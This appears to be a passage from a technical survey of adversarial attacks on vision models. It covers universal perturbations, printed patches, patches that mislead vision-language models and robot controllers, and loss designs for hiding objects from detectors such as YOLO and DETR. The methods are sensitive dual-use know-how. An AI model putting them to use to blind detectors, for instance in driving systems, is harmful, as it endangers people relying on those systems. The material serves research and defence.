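A GUAP attack computed on ResNet-152 fools VGG-19 on 92.77% of images, while one computed on VGG-19 fools ResNet-152 on only 31.97%. The team suggests that GUAP overfits when trained on a VGG network. The original algorithm showed the opposite pattern in 2016, when GoogLeNet's perturbation transferred worst. How well an attack transfers therefore depends on the method as well as the source network.

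Across the 12 pairs of different networks, the combined attack fooled an average of 69.7% of images, and noise alone at ε = 0.04 fooled 65.5%. Most of this difference comes from attacks computed on GoogLeNet, whose average rose from 74.6% with noise alone to 89.7% with the combined attack. The average for attacks computed on VGG-16 fell slightly.

### Adversarial patches

A patch avoids the main difficulty of a shared flow field, because the network receives the same pattern whatever the photograph contains. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made patches that cause classifiers to report a chosen class, such as "toaster". An attacker can print such a patch and put it in a scene without knowing what else will be in it.

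The camera may then capture the patch at any size, angle and position, so it has to work in all of them. Brown's team defined an operator A(p, x, l, t) that applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch p and pastes the result over the image x at location l. They then looked for the patch that gives

maximum of E[ log P( target class | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

where E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. Each training step pastes the patch into several images in different ways, computes the gradients for its pixels through the pasting operation, and changes the patch to raise the average. This approach is called expectation over transformation. It extends the averaging behind ordinary UAPs, so that features which work only in one position or at one angle tend to cancel out as well.

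The objective also keeps any one image from dominating the average, because the logarithm of a probability can't exceed zero.

Brown's team trained patches on five ImageNet networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For a black-box test, they trained on four and attacked the fifth. At each patch size, they tested 400 images with the patch in random places. The trained patches were far more effective than an ordinary toaster picture of the same size, so the networks respond to more than the presence of a toaster.

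In a physical test, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, it classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. The patch also had some effect on a commercial image recognition app not used in training, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. The printable version works best within 20 degrees of upright.

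A universal patch had to be much larger than an image-specific perturbation to work reliably. Brown's team compare their results with an attack that fooled a network on most CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel, or 0.1% of the image. That attacker could choose the pixel for each image and accept any wrong label, while a universal patch has to produce the same label in every image and position.

A patch can still be disguised. During training, Brown's team minimised the patch's 2-norm distance from a tie-dye pattern, not from the photograph, and applied a peace-sign-shaped mask. The disguised patch kept much of its effect.

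Averaging over transformations is useful for ordinary UAPs too. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) points out that a perturbation may change in brightness or scale before it reaches the network. UAPs from earlier methods don't withstand such changes, so the paper's algorithm looks for perturbations that do. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) offers a ready-made set of patches, based on Brown's method, for researchers who want to test a classifier without computing their own.

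Brown's team attribute the success of patches to the way image classification works. A photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so a network learns to pick out the most salient object, and the patch is more salient than real objects. They therefore expected an object detector to report a toaster where the patch is and still find everything else.

### Patches against vision-language models and robots

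Several universal attacks from 2025 and 2026 use patches against models that produce text or actions instead of labels. The attacks differ in how they position the patch.

*CaptionFool*, the attack on the captioning model BLIP, puts its patches in fixed positions, so unlike Brown's they don't have to keep working when moved. Parekh chose the positions by measuring which parts of each of the 20 training images the model attends to most and taking those that came up most often. A version that spreads the changes over single pixels had to alter 25% to 35% of the image to reach a similar success rate, compared with 1.2% for the patches. Each test used only 50 images, so a success rate of 95% has a sampling error of about 3 points.

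Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a patch's position matters in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*. Their attack, HardPatch, uses only the model's text output. It divides an image into 49 squares, blanks out each in turn, and ranks the squares by how much the model's answer changes. It then replaces up to four of the most sensitive squares with noise and improves the noise by trial and error.

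The team scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how similar the model's answer was to a chosen text. Image-specific attacks on four models scored 0.80 to 0.88 on photographs of everyday scenes. When the team chose the squares at random, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.74.

In the universal version, the same patches go on every image, so HardPatch ranks the squares by their average sensitivity. This version needed more queries and scored lower. Ai's team explain that the sensitive regions are in different places in different images, so no fixed set of squares suits them all. An attacker who had to choose the squares in advance, from other images, might do worse still, because the team averaged the sensitivities over the test images.

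*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) applies Brown's approach to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. A single patch has to work throughout a task, so the method pastes it into each video frame with a random position, skew and rotation. The patch's area has a fixed limit, and these transformations preserve it. The method optimizes the patch to push the robot's actions away from the correct ones.

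*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a universal patch computed on one vision-language model was also effective on three others.

Attacks that transform an image have received less attention than attacks that add noise to it. According to *NAPPure* (2025), mainstream attacks all use additive perturbations, and researchers have tested purification defences, which clean an image before classification, mainly against these attacks.

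### Comparing unlike budgets

A max-norm bound of 0.04, a flow budget of 0.1 and a patch that covers 5% of the image have no common unit, so attacks with different kinds of limits are hard to compare. GUAP's combined attack, for example, uses both noise and a flow field. At ε = 0.04, it can do everything that noise alone can do at the same bound, and more, so a higher fooling rate is expected. The result at ε = 0.03 is more informative, because the combined attack still fools all four networks on more images than noise alone does at ε = 0.04. Whether it is a better attack depends on which of the two sets of images looks more natural.

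In 2020, the GUAP team measured 2-norm distances and found that, for noise levels above 0.02, combining flow with weaker noise gave smaller distances than using stronger noise alone. The 2-norm exaggerates how visible a moved edge is, as the one-pixel shift example shows, so this comparison is, if anything, unfavourable to the flow.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used two measures of image similarity designed to match human perception. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, and LPIPS runs both images through a convolutional network and compares the activations. At similar fooling rates on GoogLeNet, the combined attack usually stayed closer to the original images by both measures.

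LPIPS could provide a common budget for all kinds of attack. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes this, bounding the LPIPS distance instead of a p-norm. LPIPS scales the activations at each position to length 1 and weights the differences according to a collection of human judgements.

But LPIPS relies on a neural network, which an attacker can also fool. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that changes people can't see often reverse which of two images such a measure rates as closer to a third. This matters especially for UAPs because they are faint patterns that cause large changes in a convolutional network's activations. LPIPS may therefore overestimate how visible UAP noise is, which would favour the attack that uses less of it.

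*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines an unrestricted adversarial example by its effect on human viewers instead of by a norm. People must still give the altered image its original label while the model gets it wrong. On average, they must also rate it as at most 0.2 points more modified than a real image, a tolerance the researchers chose for their rating scale.

Fazlija's team tested six image-specific attacks with 346 participants. Three changed colours and three used diffusion models, which generate images. None of the six met the standard, even though earlier papers had presented such attacks as hard to notice, often based only on automatic measures. GPT-4o, which the team tried as a cheaper first check, consistently flagged the altered images for four of the six.

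Most patches would fail this test, since they are plainly visible by design. Ai's team still argues that its patches are less noticeable than noise over the whole image, because the noise needed a bound of 64/255 to be as effective. They base this on example images, not on a study with viewers.

Testing whether viewers notice the distortion from a universal flow field would require many different photographs. The GUAP team chose τ = 0.1 after looking at examples, and found that some pictures showed no obvious distortion even at higher values. Straight lines, however, became visibly curved once τ exceeded 0.1.

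## Why object detectors are a harder target for a single perturbation

A universal perturbation has to change only one prediction per image to fool a classifier. A detector makes thousands of predictions per image, and an attacker who wants to hide every object has to change all the predictions that could reveal an object.

Many experiments attack the detector that Redmon and Farhadi introduced in *YOLOv3* (2018). It lays three grids over the image and predicts three boxes in each cell, each starting from a preset shape called an anchor box. For an image of 416 by 416 pixels, the grids are 13, 26 and 52 cells wide, so the number of candidate boxes is

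3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 10,647

*Phantom Sponges* (2022) points out that this number depends only on the size of the image, so an empty street produces as many candidates as a crowded one. Each candidate has four coordinates, an objectness score and 80 class scores, so the network outputs 904,995 numbers per image, compared with 1,000 for an ImageNet classifier.

### The terms of the loss

Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, write the training loss of YOLOv4, a successor to YOLOv3, as a sum of three terms:

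Loss = L_objectness + L_class + L_position

Which terms apply to a box depends on whether training matches it to an object. YOLOv3 matches each object to the single anchor box that overlaps it most. The matched box should have an objectness of 1, and every other box should have an objectness of 0. If o is the predicted objectness, the first term is

L_objectness = −Σ log(o), over matched boxes − λ Σ log(1 − o), over unmatched boxes

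where λ is between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of the unmatched boxes, which are far more numerous.

The class term is a separate binary cross-entropy for each class, because two labels such as "woman" and "person" can both apply to the same object. The position term in YOLOv3 is the squared error of the four box coordinates. YOLOv4 instead uses 1 minus the intersection over union of the predicted and true boxes, plus penalties for errors in the box's centre and aspect ratio.

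*Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) explains that unmatched boxes have no class or position term. In a photograph with three objects, these terms therefore cover only 3 of the 10,647 boxes. YOLOv3 entirely ignores an anchor box during training if it overlaps an object by more than 0.5 but is not the best match.

An attacker can fool a classifier by increasing its training loss, but this works less well for hiding objects from a detector. Increasing the objectness term lowers the scores of matched boxes, which hides objects, but it also raises the scores of unmatched boxes, which creates false detections. The loss has no term for ignored boxes, even though they overlap the object enough to detect it. An attacker who wants an empty output therefore needs a different loss.

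Objectness is still the most useful of the three terms to attack. In tests on YOLOv4, Choi and Tian found that image-specific attacks on objectness were more effective than attacks on the class or position terms, by about 45% on one set of traffic images and 44% on another. A likely reason is that the detector discards any box with low objectness, whatever its class and position.

### Dilution by background boxes

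In most photographs, nearly all candidate boxes already have scores close to zero. Suppose an attacker minimises the average objectness over all boxes, and 20 boxes around one object have an objectness of 0.9 while the other 10,627 have 0.001. The average is 0.0027, and hiding the object completely would lower it only to 0.001.

The small size of this change does no harm by itself, because a signed gradient step has the same length however small the gradient is. The relative weight of the boxes matters more. The slope of a score s with respect to the network's raw output is s(1 − s), which is 0.09 for a score of 0.9 and about 0.001 for a score of 0.001. The slopes add up to 1.8 for the 20 important boxes and 10.6 for the background boxes. In the worst case, where the background gradients all point the same way, they would influence the update about six times as much as the important boxes,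 even though the detector discards the background boxes anyway. In practice, many of the background gradients would cancel out.

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues measured a similar dilution on a segmentation network in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017). They computed a universal perturbation to remove pedestrians from the network's map of a street scene while leaving the rest of the map unchanged. Pedestrians cover few pixels, so most of the loss came from the background. With equal weights on all pixels, the perturbation hid 41% of pedestrian pixels. With a weight of 0.9999 on pedestrian pixels and 0.0001 on the others, it hid 92%, but the share of background pixels that kept their label fell from 96% to 86%.

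Averaging over boxes can also favour objects of a certain size. YOLOv3 uses its coarse grid to find large objects and its fine grid to find small ones. The middle grid has only 19% of the candidate boxes, but *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) found that it produced 62.8% of the boxes with a confidence above 0.5 on a set of pedestrian photographs. A pattern computed from all such boxes may therefore work mainly against people who appear medium-sized in the image. To compensate, the researchers halved the size of the images before passing them to YOLOv3.

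### Conflicts between boxes and between terms

Gradients from different images partly cancel when an attacker averages them, and so do gradients from different boxes in one image. The areas of the image that influence neighbouring boxes overlap, so the attacker can't choose the pixels for each box separately. If brightening a pixel lowers the score of a box around a car but raises the score of a box around the cyclist next to it, no change to that pixel lowers both scores.

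Metzen's team describe how cross-entropy makes such conflicts worse. Even after an output has the attacker's chosen label, raising its confidence still lowers the loss, so the attack keeps optimizing that output. The slope of cross-entropy is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the chosen label. Four pixels with a p of 0.8 have a combined slope of 0.8, while one pixel with a p of 0.4 has a slope of 0.6. The four pixels already changed can therefore outweigh the one the attack still has to change. To prevent this, Metzen's team set a pixel's loss to zero once p exceeds 0.75. An attack on a single image for a classifier doesn't have this problem, because there is only one output.

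The class and position terms can also conflict. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) compared the gradients of the two terms on SSD, another detector that scores a fixed set of boxes, and found that they differed in size and often in direction. The gradients were not opposed, however, and attacking either term also made the other task less accurate, probably because both tasks share most of the network.

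Choi and Tian found a wider separation on YOLOv4. They computed many adversarial images from one traffic photograph and plotted them in two dimensions. Images made with the class term and images made with the position term formed separate groups, with those made with the objectness term in between. Such plots can distort distances, so this is only weak evidence that the terms are incompatible.

Combining the loss terms doesn't necessarily make an attack more useful. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) used adversarial images as extra training data, and found that attacking the total loss produced detectors that were about the same as, or worse than, those produced by attacking the class term alone. Zhang and Wang avoid the conflict between the terms by computing one adversarial image for each term and keeping the one that raises the total loss more.

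An attacker can also adjust the weights of the terms while computing the perturbation. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) did this for networks that drive a car by outputting a steering angle and an acceleration. It computed one perturbation for all the frames of a driving video and kept changing the two weights so that both errors grew at a similar rate. This worked better than equal weights in most cases. A universal perturbation can therefore serve two objectives at once, although a detector with several objects in view has many more.

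### Boxes that change after every update

An attack also changes which boxes the detector reports. Suppose a detector reports boxes with a score of at least 0.5, and one update to the perturbation lowers a box from 0.60 to 0.45 but raises its neighbour from 0.45 to 0.55. The detector still finds the object, now with the neighbouring box. If the attacker's loss covers only the boxes reported on the clean image, it doesn't include that neighbour.

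In two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, a region proposal network first picks out the regions most likely to contain an object. A second stage then classifies each of these proposals and refines its position. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that a perturbation that fools the detector on the original proposals can also change which proposals the network produces, and the second stage may still classify the new ones correctly.

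### Neighbours that survive suppression

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicate boxes, but a duplicate can replace the top box if a perturbation lowers the top box's score. Suppose three overlapping boxes around a car have scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. On the clean image, NMS keeps the first and deletes the other two. If a perturbation lowers the first score to 0.1, NMS keeps the second box instead, and the detector still reports the car in almost the same place.

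An attacker can't easily include this replacement in the loss, because the fixed rules of NMS are not differentiable, as Wang, Li and colleagues note in *Daedalus* (2019). The gradient shows how to lower the first box's score, but not that the second box will take its place.

To hide an object from a detector, a perturbation must suppress every box that could report it. If it suppresses each box with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, a classifier that makes one decision would fail 99% of the time at the same rate. But if 20 boxes could each report an object, the probability of hiding it is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. For a photograph with seven such objects, and therefore 140 boxes, the probability of hiding them all falls to 24%.

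In practice, boxes around the same object depend on nearly the same pixels, so they tend to fail together rather than independently, which helps the attacker. If all 20 boxes around an object always failed together, the perturbation would hide one object 99% of the time and all seven 93% of the time. The actual figure for seven objects would probably lie between 24% and 93%, depending on how strongly the boxes' failures are correlated.

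The difficulty also depends on the attacker's goal. A detector's thousands of candidate boxes help an attacker who wants to create false detections, because raising the confidence of only some of them is enough, whereas hiding an object requires suppressing every box that could detect it. The Daedalus attack raises the confidence of many boxes and shrinks them until they no longer overlap, so NMS does not delete them. Wang and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image and made 99.9% of the reported detections false.

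### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie's team designed one of the earliest systematic attacks on detectors, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), around the problem of many targets. A target is anything the network classifies separately. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares the numbers: a classifier has one target per image, a segmentation network has one per pixel, and a detector could in principle have one for every possible rectangle, a number that grows with the square of the number of pixels. DAG limits itself to the region proposals and computes a perturbation for one image as follows:

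1. It assigns a wrong label to each proposal, so that a dog might have to become a train.
2. It finds the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly, called the active target set.
3. For each active proposal, it computes the gradient of the wrong label's score minus the right label's score, and adds these gradients together.
4. It rescales the sum so that the largest change to any pixel value is 0.5, and adds it to the image.
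5. It returns to the second step until the active set is empty or it has made 150 updates.

DAG removes a proposal from the sum once it is misclassified, so the gradient depends only on the proposals that are still classified correctly. If a later update restores a proposal's correct label, DAG adds it back.

The active set doesn't solve the problem of new proposals, so Xie's team also attacked many more boxes than the detector would use. The region proposal network has its own NMS step, which normally deletes proposals that overlap a better one by more than 0.7. Raising this limit to 0.9 increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. Any new proposal was then likely to be only a few pixels away from one that DAG had attacked, and was usually misclassified too. With more proposals, DAG produced stronger perturbations but needed more updates.

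Studies of detectors usually report mean average precision (mAP) instead of a fooling rate. mAP combines the share of objects that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, averaged over the classes. A perfect detector has an mAP of 100%. In most of these tests, a detection counts as correct if its box has the right class and overlaps the true box with an intersection over union of at least 0.5.

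On four versions of Faster R-CNN, DAG reduced mAP from 58.7–72.1% to 2.0–5.9%. The same perturbations with their rows and columns shuffled lowered mAP by less than half a point, so the errors came from the pattern and not just the amount of noise. The attack was much weaker when transferred between networks. Perturbations computed on a version based on ZFNet, a small network, lowered the mAP of the VGG-16 version only from 69.1% to 66.0%.

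These results show that a small perturbation can fool a detector on every box in one photograph. But DAG's active set depends on where the objects are in that photograph, and a universal perturbation has to work without that information.

### Attacks on the region proposal network

If the region proposal network suggests no useful regions, the second stage has nothing to classify. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, therefore attacked only the first stage. They minimised

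Σ z log(s) + Σ z ‖Δ − τ‖²

where both sums run over all proposals, s is a proposal's score, Δ holds the four corrections that the network makes to the box's position and size, and τ is a set of absurdly large corrections. The first sum lowers the scores and the second distorts the boxes, so that a proposal that survives is in the wrong place. The factor z is 1 for a proposal that overlaps an object by more than 0.1 and has a score above 0.4, and 0 for every other proposal.

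Without this factor, the logarithm would give the most influence to proposals with almost no chance of surviving. Its slope with respect to the network's raw output is 1 − s, which is 0.99 for a score of 0.01 and 0.05 for a score of 0.95. The cut-off at 0.4 removes the low-scoring proposals, though a proposal at 0.5 still has ten times the influence of one at 0.95.

The attack lowered the mAP of a VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN from 59.2% to 5.1%, and the mAP of four other versions to between 10.5% and 17.3%. Random noise changed mAP by less than one point. The team also tested the perturbations on R-FCN, a two-stage detector not used to compute them. The best single perturbation lowered its mAP from 60.1% to 52.0%, and a scaled sum of five perturbations from different networks lowered it to 47.0%.

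The paper calls the attack universal because it works against many detectors, but Li's team computed a new perturbation for each photograph.

### Sums, maximums and thresholds

DAG and the attack on the region proposal network both sum a loss over selected boxes. An attacker can instead minimise only the highest score in the image. This matches the goal exactly, because a detector reports nothing if and only if its highest score is below the threshold. This loss also ignores the background.

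The drawback of using the maximum is that only one box per image affects each update. In the car example, the gradient first lowers the score of the box at 0.95. Once that score falls below 0.90, the gradient switches to the second box, and the first box's score may rise again. With a batch of eight photographs, each with seven objects and 20 boxes per object, the maximum uses the gradients of 8 boxes per update, while a sum over all boxes above the threshold uses 1,120. The sum gives a steadier direction but lets crowded photographs dominate the update.

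If the loss ignores every box that scores below the detector's threshold, say 0.5, an attack can stop with many boxes at 0.49, and a slight change in the image may push them back above the threshold. *Fooling Object Detectors* (2021) lowers the threshold during the attack from 0.5 to 0.3 for YOLOv4 and from 0.3 to 0.1 for Faster R-CNN, so that more boxes count towards the loss. The researchers did this to stabilise the perturbation, because their code only approximated how the detectors resize images.

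A compromise is to attack a fixed number of boxes for each object. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NumbOD*, argue that the large number of boxes makes it unclear what an attack should target. For each object, they select the boxes that overlap it most and, separately, the boxes that overlap it most and have the right class. They then move the corners of these boxes towards the corner of the image and raise the boxes' background scores. The attack computes a separate perturbation for each image. It lowered the mAP of nine detectors on everyday photographs from 47.6–60.8% to at most 5.5%.

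A second stage evidently gives a detector little protection against an attack that is strong enough and computed for the image. In Zhou's tests, the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN fell to 0.4%, while the one-stage detectors YOLO and VFNet fell to 0.6% and 5.5%. However, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment that found two-stage detectors harder to attack than one-stage detectors, possibly because each of their features depends on a smaller area of the image.

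### Many objects and many images

A single perturbation that has to fool a detector on all the objects in one photograph is similar to a universal perturbation that has to fool a classifier on many photographs. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, make this connection explicit. An attacker maximises the average loss over many images for a classifier, and for a detector

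Σ L(Oⱼ, x + v), over the objects Oⱼ in one image x

Chen's team capped the class and position losses of each object at 6, much as Shafahi and colleagues capped the loss of each image. In both cases, a term without an upper limit can dominate the total loss.

Real scenes add a further imbalance, because one class may have many more objects than another. If a room contains nine chairs and a dog, an average over objects gives the dog a tenth of the weight, and the attack may leave the dog visible to the detector. Chen's team first average the losses within each class and then average over the classes, which raises the dog's share to half.

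They tested this on SSD with a max-norm of 8 and ten updates per image. On PASCAL VOC, where most photographs contain few objects, attacking only the class loss reduced mAP from 75.2% to 1.2%, and the class-balanced attack reduced it to 0.6%. On COCO, whose photographs contain more objects from more classes, attacking only the class loss reduced mAP from 45.1% to 3.0%, and the balanced attack reduced it to 0.3%. Balancing the classes helped more on COCO, as expected from the dominance problem.

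Capping alone did not have this effect. On PASCAL VOC, the attack with capped losses but no class balancing left an mAP of 1.5%, higher than the 1.1% left by the method of Zhang and Wang. The balanced attack did not work better on every class. For cars, it left an average precision of 9.2%, compared with 1.0% with capping alone.

Chen's team call their perturbation universal because it covers all the objects in a photograph, but they compute it for that photograph only. A perturbation that is universal across photographs has to satisfy both sums at once:

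(1/N) Σ Σ L(Oᵢⱼ, xᵢ + v), over images i and their objects j

With 100 photographs and seven objects in each, one vector has to work on 700 objects.

An attacker who knows the photograph can use the pixels around a dog mainly against the dog and those around a chair mainly against the chair. A universal perturbation can't be divided up this way, because the same pixels may cover a dog in one photograph, half a bus in the next and empty sky in a third. Its pattern has to work at every position and on objects of every size.

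### Segmentation as a test case

Universal perturbations work against semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel, so the number of outputs is probably not the main obstacle with object detectors. GD-UAP disrupts segmentation networks without training images, and Metzen's team showed that a universal perturbation can control their output.

They attacked FCN-8s on street scenes of 1,024 by 512 pixels. The network labels every pixel, so it has 524,288 outputs per scene, about 49 times the number of candidate boxes in YOLOv3. They chose one segmentation map and computed a single perturbation to make the network produce that map for every scene. The loss was the cross-entropy averaged over all pixels, and each update used the gradient averaged over all 2,975 training images. The table shows the share of pixels that received the chosen label in 500 new images.

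| Max-norm bound | Pixels with the chosen label |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% |
| 5 | 80.3% |
| 10 | 91.0% |
| 20 | 96.3% |

Metzen and colleagues had not assumed the attack would succeed, because the image areas that influence different pixels overlap so much. The perturbation also generalised to another collection of street scenes, where 78% of pixels received the chosen label. On a different network, PSPNet, it ruined the output but did not produce the chosen map.

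Experiments with DAG also suggest that the number of targets doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to attack. Xie's team write that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation networks because they have more targets. But DAG needed an average of 47 and 41 updates for the two detectors, and 32 and 54 for the two segmentation networks. Among the networks based on VGG-16, the detector took fewer updates than the segmentation network.

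A large number of outputs therefore doesn't prevent a universal perturbation from working. Detectors differ from segmentation models in how their outputs combine. In segmentation each pixel counts once, so changing 91% of the pixels is 91% of a complete success. If a perturbation suppressed each of a detector's boxes independently with 91% probability, an object with 20 boxes would disappear only 15% of the time, because one remaining box is enough to report it.

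The segmentation task was also easier because each pixel had the same chosen label in every scene, so the gradients from different images agreed more often than they would for a goal that depends on the image. Street scenes also have similar layouts, with road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, while COCO photographs vary far more.

Removing pedestrians is closer to hiding objects from a detector, because pedestrians can appear in different places. With a max-norm of 10, the perturbation hid every pedestrian pixel in the training images and 92% of them in new images. The remaining 8% could reveal parts of many people, so the perturbation may have completely hidden fewer than 92% of pedestrians.

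For this task, Metzen's team built the perturbation from a repeated square tile, which limits how closely the perturbation can fit the training images. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrian pixels in new images but changed more of the background. This result is consistent with the need for a pattern that works wherever an object appears.

### Transformer detectors

Detection transformers such as DETR remove one of the obstacles. According to Nguyen and colleagues, they predict the final boxes directly and don't rely on NMS. During training, Hungarian matching pairs each object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairs that fit best overall, so the network learns not to report the same object twice. If an attack suppresses the box for a car, there should be fewer spare boxes to replace it.

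The other difficulties remain because a photograph can contain many objects, each with a class and a position. Transformers use attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each prediction, so attacks that worked on convolutional detectors may not carry over. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, report that perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN generally perform poorly against transformers. Another earlier attack had almost no effect on a detector based on Swin, a widely used vision transformer.

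Their own method, AFOG, makes the altered image

x + A ⊙ P

where P is the perturbation and A is a map that multiplies the change at each pixel. If P would brighten a pixel by 4 levels and A is 1.5 there, the pixel brightens by 6. Projection keeps the total change within the budget. A starts at 1 everywhere, and the attack updates both A and P ten times to increase a loss summed over all the detected objects. The map usually concentrates on the objects at first and then spreads to other areas, including the sky above a boat in one example. Learning the map improved the attack by up to 30.6% compared with leaving it out.

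AFOG lowered the mAP of a DETR model from 42.1% to 4.1%, and that of a larger Swin-based detector from 56.8% to 7.3%. AlignDETR's mAP fell less, from 51.4% to 18.1%. Zhou's team, using their selected boxes, lowered Deformable DETR's mAP from 60.8% to 1.7%. Removing NMS evidently doesn't make a detector safe from image-specific attacks, but neither experiment shows how much the lack of spare boxes helped the attacker.

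Yahn's team also tried a version of AFOG that moves the output towards an empty list instead of away from the original detections. It reduced mAP more than the standard version on 11 of 12 detectors, and AlignDETR's mAP fell to 1.6%. An empty list is the same goal for every object, which may reduce conflict between their gradients. The goal is also the same for every image, so a universal perturbation could use it too. The attention maps are harder to reuse because AFOG learns a new one for each image, and different detectors can produce different maps for the same image.

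## Universal perturbations tested on object detectors

Researchers have computed universal perturbations for object detectors. Some hide objects, which requires suppressing every predicted box that could cover them. Others add false detections, which is easier.

### Universal Dense Object Suppression

*Universal adversarial perturbations against object detection* (Li, Zhang and Huang, 2021) adapted the original UAP algorithm to detectors. Its method, Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS), still updates the perturbation v one image at a time, but the extra vector Δv for each image x must make the detector find no objects in x + v + Δv. *G-UAP* (Wu, Huang and Gao, 2019) had already presented a universal perturbation against detectors that use a region proposal network, and tested it on three detectors and two image datasets.

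Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used a simplified version of U-DOS. It finds Δv by gradient descent on

Σ P(r) + ‖v + Δv‖

where the sum runs over the boxes r that the detector reports on the perturbed image, and P(r) is the box's highest class probability. The second term is the sum of the absolute pixel changes divided by the number of pixels. Because the first term uses the boxes on the perturbed image, a neighbouring box that replaces a suppressed one enters the loss as soon as the detector reports it. The original U-DOS also raised the probability of the background class. Teli and Oh dropped this part because some detectors have no such class.

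Li's team introduced two measures of success. For N images and a confidence threshold θ, they are

image-level blind degree = (images with at least one detection above θ) / N

instance-level blind degree = (detections above θ in all images) / N

Despite the name, a lower blind degree means that the detector finds less. The image-level and instance-level measures can rank perturbations differently. Suppose a detector finds four objects in each of ten photographs. A perturbation that hides three of the four in every photograph hides 30 objects in total, and has an image-level blind degree of 1 and an instance-level blind degree of 1. Another perturbation hides all four objects in five photographs and none in the other five. It hides only 20 objects, and has an image-level blind degree of 0.5 and an instance-level blind degree of 2.

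Neither measure compares the detections with the true objects, so a false box counts as much as a correct one. Teli and Oh also set the confidence threshold θ to 0.7, so an object whose confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.65 counts as hidden, although a system with a threshold of 0.5 would still report it.

Teli and Oh tested Faster R-CNN on five COCO categories that matter for driving, using a separate perturbation with a max-norm of 10 for each category. They used only photographs in which the detector found at least one object of the category before the attack, so the results exclude objects it would have missed anyway. The perturbations made the detector miss cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs in most images of each category, but people were harder to hide.

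As the perturbation grew, people were the most resistant category by both measures, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. Apart from trucks and traffic lights, which swap places, this matches the order of how often the categories appear in the detector's training data, from 64,115 samples for people and 12,251 for cars down to 1,734 for stop signs. More varied training examples may therefore make a category harder to hide. The order below first place is not stable, though, since stop signs moved from last to second by the image-level measure when Teli and Oh instead varied the number of passes over the images.

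### The universal version of TOG

An attacker who increases a detector's training loss hides some objects but also creates false ones. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, avoid this conflict by decreasing the training loss for an image with no objects in it. No candidate box then has an object to match, so the class and position terms disappear and only one term remains:

Loss = −Σ log(1 − oᵢ), over all candidate boxes

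Here oᵢ is the objectness of box i. This loss also reduces the influence of the background, because its slope with respect to the network's raw output is oᵢ. In the earlier example, 20 boxes around an object had an objectness of 0.9 and 10,627 background boxes had 0.001. Under the TOG loss, the slopes add up to 18 for the boxes around the object and 10.6 for the background. When the attacker minimises the average objectness instead, the slopes for the boxes around the object add up to only 1.8.

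To train the universal perturbation, Chow's team made up to 50 passes over 12,800 images and limited the max-norm to 0.031 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 8 brightness levels. The table compares the detectors' mAP under this perturbation with their mAP under the team's image-specific attack, which has the same aim and limit. VOC means PASCAL VOC, and the two versions of YOLOv3 differ in the network that extracts features.

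| Detector | Images | Clean mAP | Image-specific perturbations | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | VOC | 83.4% | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | VOC | 72.5% | 0.6% | 20.4% |
| SSD, 300 × 300 pixels | VOC | 78.1% | 5.6% | 31.8% |
| SSD, 512 × 512 pixels | VOC | 79.8% | 9.9% | 46.2% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | COCO | 54.9% | 0.5% | 12.7% |

The universal perturbations removed between 42% and 83% of the clean mAP, while the image-specific ones removed at least 88%. Random noise is unlikely to explain drops this large, since it lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by less than one point in the 2018 attack on region proposal networks.

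The universal perturbation for the MobileNet version took 8 hours to compute, but adding it to a new image took about a millisecond. The image-specific attack took 0.37 seconds per image. Chow's team call the universal attack black-box because the attacker doesn't need the detector when adding the perturbation to a new image. But the rates in the table are white-box results, since the team tested each perturbation on the detector used to compute it. Their only evidence that the perturbations transfer between detectors is one photograph of a cyclist. The perturbation for the smaller SSD made the larger one miss every object in it, but on the two versions of YOLOv3 it caused wrong or extra boxes and wrong labels.

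### Problems with mean average precision

Chow's team also made image-specific perturbations that fill the detector's output with false objects. These reduced the mAP of the Darknet-53 version of YOLOv3 on VOC to 1.4%, close to the 0.3% left by the perturbations that hide objects.

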